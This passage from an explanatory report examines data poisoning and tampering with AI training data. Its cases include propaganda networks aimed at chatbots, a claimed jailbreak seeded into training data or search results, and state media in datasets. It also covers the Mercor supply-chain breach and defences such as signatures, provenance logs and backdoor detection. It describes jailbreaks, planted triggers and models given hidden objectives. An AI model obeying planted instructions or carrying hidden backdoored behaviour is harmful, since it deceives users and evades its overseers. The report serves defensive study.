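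Besides the volume of propaganda, there is some evidence that it is intended to influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told an audience there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, but he isn't known to run the Pravda sites. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, who says that state-backed outlets often publish mainly to infect AI models with false claims.

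In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who already believed it, and as someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no information.

The chatbots linked to Pravda articles in 56 of the answers, which is strong evidence that they found those pages by searching. The other false answers could have come from training, from search results the chatbots didn't cite, or from other websites repeating the same claims. The audit didn't separate these possibilities.

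Later in 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a smaller audit of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated false claims, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly when reliable outlets had written little about the subject, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information more than successful manipulation.

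Much of the difference between the two audits' results probably comes from the questions they used. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, which is a reasonable test of a chatbot's safeguards but a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Neither audit measured how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims across all the questions people ask.

The explanation based on information gaps also doesn't rule out manipulation. Subjects that reliable outlets ignore are good targets for anyone who wants to influence a chatbot, whether through search results or training data. The network's pages are open to crawlers, so some have probably entered training datasets. But the audits tested finished products, so they can't show that any model learned from those pages.

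### The DeepSeek claim

The most widely repeated claim of successful poisoning concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Someone using the name Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks (prompts meant to make models ignore their safety rules) in a public GitHub repository. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) claims that DeepSeek trained on this repository and that R1 therefore dropped its safeguards when a prompt referred to Pliny's work.

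Their evidence is that one such prompt worked without a live internet connection. They didn't examine DeepSeek's training data, which isn't public, or try a comparable prompt that left Pliny out. The prompt also asked the model to behave as if it had no restrictions, which might have worked on R1 without any planted text. A week earlier, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had reported that R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts.

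A better test would run the prompt many times with Pliny's name and many times with an invented one. If the prompt worked only with the real name, R1 must have learned something about Pliny. Even then, it could have learned it from news articles and social media posts about jailbreaking, without being trained on the repository.

At about the same time, Pliny made a similar claim about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from Alibaba. The Stack quotes Pliny as saying that the attack used the model's search tool to find instructions "I seeded into the internet months ago". The remark is evidence that Pliny planted text for AI systems to find, but this text reached the model through its search tool, which shows that planted text can work without entering training.

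Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek case as proof that such attacks "are already occurring in the wild", but they cite only the original post for it. Nobody appears to have confirmed the claim independently. It is plausible, because DeepSeek does use material from GitHub, but one successful prompt isn't enough to establish it.

### State media in training data

The best evidence of outside influence on training data concerns government-controlled news. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence from an open dataset to commercial chatbots, focusing mainly on China, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026).

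The team searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset, for text that shared five-word sequences with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the match rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, 24% matched. The 24% figure matters more for what a model learns about Chinese politics, because pages on unrelated subjects such as cooking or football don't give the model other accounts of China's leaders.

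Commercial developers don't publish their datasets, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorized phrases that are distinctive of state media. When given the first half of a phrase, the models produced the expected ending 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary web pages. The phrases were therefore probably in the training data, although some may have come from other sites that quoted or reprinted the articles.

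To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 documents, the new model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about Chinese politics, where 50% would have meant no change. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

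The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The articles were concentrated at the end of the model's training, whereas CulturaX contains about 60 other Chinese documents for each one. Chinese also made up only about 0.13% of Llama 2's pretraining data, according to Meta, so there was less text to offset the influence of the new articles.

Finished commercial models lean the same way. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which language each had been written in. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government and leaders in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also held for questions from real users and for prompts about Russia and North Korea. One of the audits used GPT-3.5, according to Hendrix, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

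The team then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but the language made little difference where the press was freest. This is a correlation, and differences in public opinion or in post-training could explain part of it. The Llama experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation, but it can't show how much of the gap state media causes.

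None of these findings shows that a government was trying to change AI models. China's media controls are much older than chatbots and serve to influence human readers. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a commentary on their own results, Waight, Yang and colleagues say that governments may shape training data "inadvertently". Part of the influence also comes from critical articles that censors prevent from appearing. Crawlers can't collect these articles, and their absence leaves no suspicious documents for a developer to find.

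The researchers do warn that states might exploit this route deliberately in future. A government could do so by publishing more of what it already publishes, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when its purpose had changed.

### Resistance by artists and site owners

Some artists and site owners openly try to make their work harmful to models that train on it. Nightshade, a free program that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, alters pictures in ways people barely notice. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns a false association and may, for example, draw a cat when asked for a dog. Shan's team found that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator.

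People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days. There is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial model, though a developer would have no reason to publicise such damage. LightShed, a tool presented in a 2025 study, detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, so a developer that looks for them can probably remove most of them. The Chicago team says its goal is to make unlicensed images more expensive to use, so that developers buy licences instead, but nobody has measured whether that has happened.

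Decoy pages mainly waste a crawler's time. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, leads crawlers through an endless series of generated pages, which it can fill with meaningless text. Cloudflare introduced a similar service, AI Labyrinth, two months later. Cloudflare said its decoy pages used real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so they aren't designed to corrupt a model.

Poison Fountain, whose deliberately faulty code mostly passed an open filter in the *Anti-AI in the Wild* tests, has a more aggressive aim. Futurism reports that the campaign began in January 2026 and that its members work for major American AI companies, according to an anonymous source who spoke to The Register. Members ask site owners to add links that lead crawlers to the faulty material. Futurism says only that the campaign could seriously damage AI models "in theory".

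Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes The Register, says the campaign was inspired by Anthropic's work on poisoning, because a few malicious documents are supposedly enough to degrade a model. Anthropic's experiment doesn't support the plan, because its 250 documents made models produce gibberish only after a trigger. Poison Fountain's code has no such trigger and has to compete with all the correct code in the dataset, so making a model noticeably worse at programming would probably take far more poisoned documents.

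### The Mercor breach

The cases above involve material that anyone can publish, but in March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, a company that supplies expert data to several leading developers. They got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects other software to AI services.

A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. On 24 March, the group then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions were available for about 40 minutes and contained code that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub was unaffected.

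The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the upload to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own account is more reliable for the date. The Next Web also reports that the library is downloaded 97 million times a month. At an even rate, that would be about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many of those would have been older, safe versions.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and had brought in outside investigators. The hacking and extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Lapsus$ also published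 samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

Mercor confirmed much less than that. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor hadn't validated the four-terabyte claim. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* says Mercor's spokesperson didn't comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' and contractors' data.

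AI developers were especially concerned that Mercor's files might reveal how they select data, instruct graders and plan their training. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic made no public comment in the first days, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage.

The first class action, filed on 1 April, concerned more than 40,000 people whose names and Social Security numbers might have been exposed. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that by 23 April at least seven such lawsuits had been filed and a Meta spokesperson had confirmed the pause. The suits allege that the breach also exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

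All of these accounts describe theft, and none reports that anyone changed a demonstration, a rubric or a training environment, so there is no public evidence that the breach altered training data. That doesn't rule out tampering, because a stolen password that lets someone read a file may also let them change it. Mercor could compare the files it delivered with earlier copies, but neither Mercor nor its customers have published such a check. The stolen material could also help a future attacker, who might study the grading instructions or use a contractor's identity documents to pose as that person.

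OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* reports that the wider attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, but an AI system wrote that summary and the number needs confirmation. LiteLLM afterwards rebuilt its release system and began signing some of its releases so that users could check where a file came from. On 21 October 2026 attackers compromised the new system too, and LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that the system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. That version could steal credentials and load tools for running an attacker's commands. An intruder who could run commands inside a data vendor could change files directly.

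The confirmed case closest to training data tampering was an insider's sabotage of model training. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that press reports had exaggerated the damage. Public accounts don't establish that he altered any training data.

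## What can developers do to prevent or detect tampering?

Developers have to decide how much to spend on protection without knowing how often anyone tries to tamper with their data. They can act at every stage, from choosing a supplier to testing the finished model. *AI Data Security* recommends measures for most of these stages. The US National Security Agency published it in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, and it doesn't estimate how much tampering each measure would stop.

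The Atlantic Council found that ordinary computer security measures, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption, already address many risks to AI data, including theft. They don't address poisoned training data or backdoors, because a web page can already be poisoned when a developer legitimately collects it, and securing the page afterwards doesn't remove the poison.

### Vetting sources and vendors

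The Atlantic Council recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, adapted from the checks that banks and exporters make on their customers. If a university's website offers a dataset, for example, the developer should ask whether the university made it or only hosts it, and who can add files. The developer should also ask data vendors about the software they use, since Mercor's attackers got in through a third-party open-source library.

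The NSA and its partners also want buyers to consider requiring vendors to formally certify that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A certificate lets the buyer hold the vendor responsible, but a vendor can sign it honestly and still have missed compromised data. Nobody has published a measurement of how much tampering such vetting prevents.

A developer can afford to vet a dozen vendors, but not the 40 million hosts in one Common Crawl release. The agencies advise organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data for now. A frontier developer could hardly follow that advice, because it would lose most of its pretraining text.

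### Limiting who can change a dataset

Once the data arrives, the main danger is a dishonest employee or an intruder with an employee's password. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve every change to a dataset, and that developers use storage that nobody can overwrite. The same rules should cover the filters, because someone who secretly weakens a filter can let altered data in without touching the dataset.

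Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filtering work among teams so that few people understand the whole process. They concede that this lowers productivity, may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few who understand the whole process. Two-person approval is the better measure because it slows down only the people who change data. Neither measure stops a contractor hired to write the data from tampering with it.

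### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a vendor and a developer calculate the same hash for a set of rubrics, the rubrics arrived unchanged.

An intruder who can change a file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. Digital signatures make this much harder. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The NSA and its partners recommend that developers sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the new version. They also recommend checking the database's certificate when a training run begins and stopping the run if the check fails.

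A valid signature proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone signed it. If a contractor plants an error in a rubric before the vendor signs it, the signature will still be valid. The same problem occurred in software during the second attack on LiteLLM, when the project's own release system signed the malicious version.

Hashing takes little computing time. At four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, which a single processor core could hash in about 11 hours at one gigabyte per second. The larger drawback is discarding harmless files that have changed, such as resized pictures. Ordinary web pages have no trusted original to compare with, so a hash can detect only changes made after the developer has downloaded the page.

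### Keeping a record of where data came from

A provenance log records where each document came from, when the developer obtained it, and what happened to it afterwards. For synthetic data, it should also name the model that generated each example. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed log that accepts only new entries, so that nobody can secretly change old ones.

A log helps a developer trace how far tampering has spread once someone finds it, though it doesn't stop an attack. If a reviewer finds one altered rubric, the developer can look up everything else its contractor wrote and every model trained on that work.

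Storing a full copy of the data after every step can be expensive. For Reflection's English web text, copies of all four published stages would take up about 20 times as much space as the final version. Keeping the original text, the filtering software and a list of the documents each step removed would be much cheaper.

### Why people can check a small dataset but not the web

Suppose a web archive contains ten billion documents, of which 250 are altered, and reviewers read a random million of them. The average number of altered documents they will see is

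250 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 0.025

They therefore have about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing even one altered document. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 119 million documents, which would take one person roughly 1,000 working years at a minute each. That person would still have to recognise an altered document on sight.

Expert data is easier to check. If an order contains ten altered tasks and the developer checks each task with a probability of 5%, the chance of checking at least one altered task is

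1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%

Checking 26% of the tasks would raise the chance of finding at least one altered task to 95%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every altered task she checks. If she recognises only half of them, checking 5% of the tasks would find at least one about 22% of the time.

The developer could also have an expert check every task it buys. If the expert spends an hour on each of 5,000 tasks and the vendor charges $225 an hour, the review costs about $1.1 million. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the order costs between $1 million and $10 million, so a full check is expensive but possible. The web archive has two million times as many items, too many to check this way. Web pages are also harder to check because a reviewer usually has nothing to compare them with, whereas an expert task has a known author and an intended answer.

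### Screening content with software

Developers can use software to screen the whole archive for known attacks, statistical oddities or suspicious instructions. Screening works best when the developer knows what to look for. LightShed, for example, detected nearly all of the images altered by Nightshade. Some published poisoning attacks evade content screening. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers detection and defence weak relative to the scale of the problem. The NSA and its partners call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor".

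Banerjee and Aarne argue that even a very accurate filter isn't enough. If a filter catches 99.9% of altered documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the dataset has to submit about 250,000, which is still only 0.0025% of ten billion documents. Their arithmetic is right, but the filter still forces the attacker to produce 1,000 times as much material and place it where crawlers will find it, and deduplication may remove some of it. However, nobody has shown that a filter can catch 99.9% of unfamiliar attacks.

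Developers can tolerate some false alarms when filtering for tampering because they can delete flagged documents without reviewing them. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of ten billion documents would remove 100 million good ones, but developers' quality filters already discard much more. Deletion does more harm when the false alarms fall mostly on scarce material, such as medical papers or unusual code.

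To test a filter, a developer can plant known malicious samples and count how many the filter catches. A sudden drop could mean someone has tampered with the filter. The test gives little information about attacks that differ from the samples. The developer also has to remove any samples that get through.

The NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. But extra clean data made little difference in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and it sometimes strengthened the planted behaviour in experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

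### Comparing independent sources

A developer can order the same work from two vendors and investigate where the results differ. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make the same change at both. Ordering the work twice roughly doubles the price. The comparison works better for tasks with a definite answer than for demonstrations, since two honest lawyers will word a contract clause differently. It fails if the vendors aren't independent, for example because both rely on the same compromised software.

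For web data, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But the Pravda network has about 150 sites, so a developer would have to count separate owners rather than separate sites, and do so before deduplication removes the copies.

A developer could also accept a page only if it looked much the same in several crawls months apart. This would stop an attacker who controls the page only briefly. Wikipedia could similarly copy its articles in random order, or hold back recent edits until volunteers have reviewed them, as the guidance recommends. FineWeb's deduplication experiments suggest that pages that persist may even be better training data. The drawback is that developers would lose fresh news and anything that only one site publishes.

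### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

If a finished model does something suspicious, the developer will want to know which training examples caused it. Retraining the model without each suspected example would give an exact answer, but it is far too expensive. Researchers instead estimate an example's influence by calculating how much the change it made to the model's parameters would increase the likelihood of that behavior.

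Two projects traced models' answers back to their training data, though neither set out to find planted data. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an answer, to models with up to 52 billion parameters. OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens in seconds for training passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A matching passage may not have caused the answer, and the text that did may be worded differently.

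Banerjee and Aarne list finding the training examples behind a known bad behaviour as an open problem, though an easier one than finding every kind of poison. Hershkovitz calls this forensic work immature and costly. It also has to start from a behaviour someone has noticed, so it can't find a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried.

### Testing the finished model

The largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the US standards institute NIST tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

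The teams relied mainly on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off a planted response. For language models, one team built a program called BAIT that searches for the response instead. BAIT tries each possible first token of the response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the same continuation across many ordinary prompts.

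The table shows the best reported score for trigger inversion in six of the test rounds. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Type of model | Date of round | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | April 2021 | 0.94 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
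| Finding objects in pictures | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a narrow test. The organisers used fixed phrases as triggers and responses, and they included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier question-answering round, so they don't always lower scores.

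Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and a method that worked for images needed substantial changes before it worked for text. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. Clean models also caused false alarms, because they can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors.

Scanning time depends heavily on the method. In one object-detection round, existing scanners needed 50 hours per model on average, while a new one finished in a few minutes. But the programme didn't cover language models with more than 7 billion parameters, and Reflection's Beam is about 70 times that size. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security challenge.

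A developer who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. In tests on models that recognise street signs, deleting suspicious parameters left the trigger working 24% of the time and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The best method reported for the same test corrected the model's internal signals while it ran, which reduced the trigger's success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, so retraining the model may be the safest remedy, though it is also the most expensive.

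Human investigators do better when they can see the training data. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experiment used only one model, but it suggests that an outside auditor who can only use the finished model will miss a lot.

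### What developers report, and what outsiders can verify

Frontier developers report using a few of these measures, mostly for other purposes. For example, Anthropic deduplicates its data, and Reflection uses many models to rewrite text. Anthropic's system cards since 2025 have also described tests for hidden goals. The company has said that two people must approve access to its model weights (the parameters of a finished model), mainly to prevent theft. Developers disclose almost nothing about whether they sign their datasets, log every change or measure how much planted data their filters catch.

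Signatures, logs, two-person approval and full checks of the most sensitive expert data are the best value, because they cost little compared with a frontier training run and protect the stages where one person can supply a large share of the data. Developers will remain less sure that web text is free of tampering, at any realistic price. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend treating even a tested model as potentially compromised, by monitoring its actions and limiting what it can do on its own.

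Secrecy makes these protections stronger but harder to verify. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters confidential, while the NSA and its partners want developers to vouch for their filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results. Developers could do both by publishing the share of planted test samples that a filter caught, without describing the samples or the filter. Customers would still have to trust the developer's own test unless an independent group had chosen the samples.

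Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems and that private security firms try to poison their models, starting with one or two volunteer companies. The firms would work on separate copies of the models, because a successful attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The results would be classified, and other developers would receive only anonymised lessons. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to run such an exercise for pretraining data. A planted behaviour may disappear in post-training, so a realistic test would have to include the whole training process.
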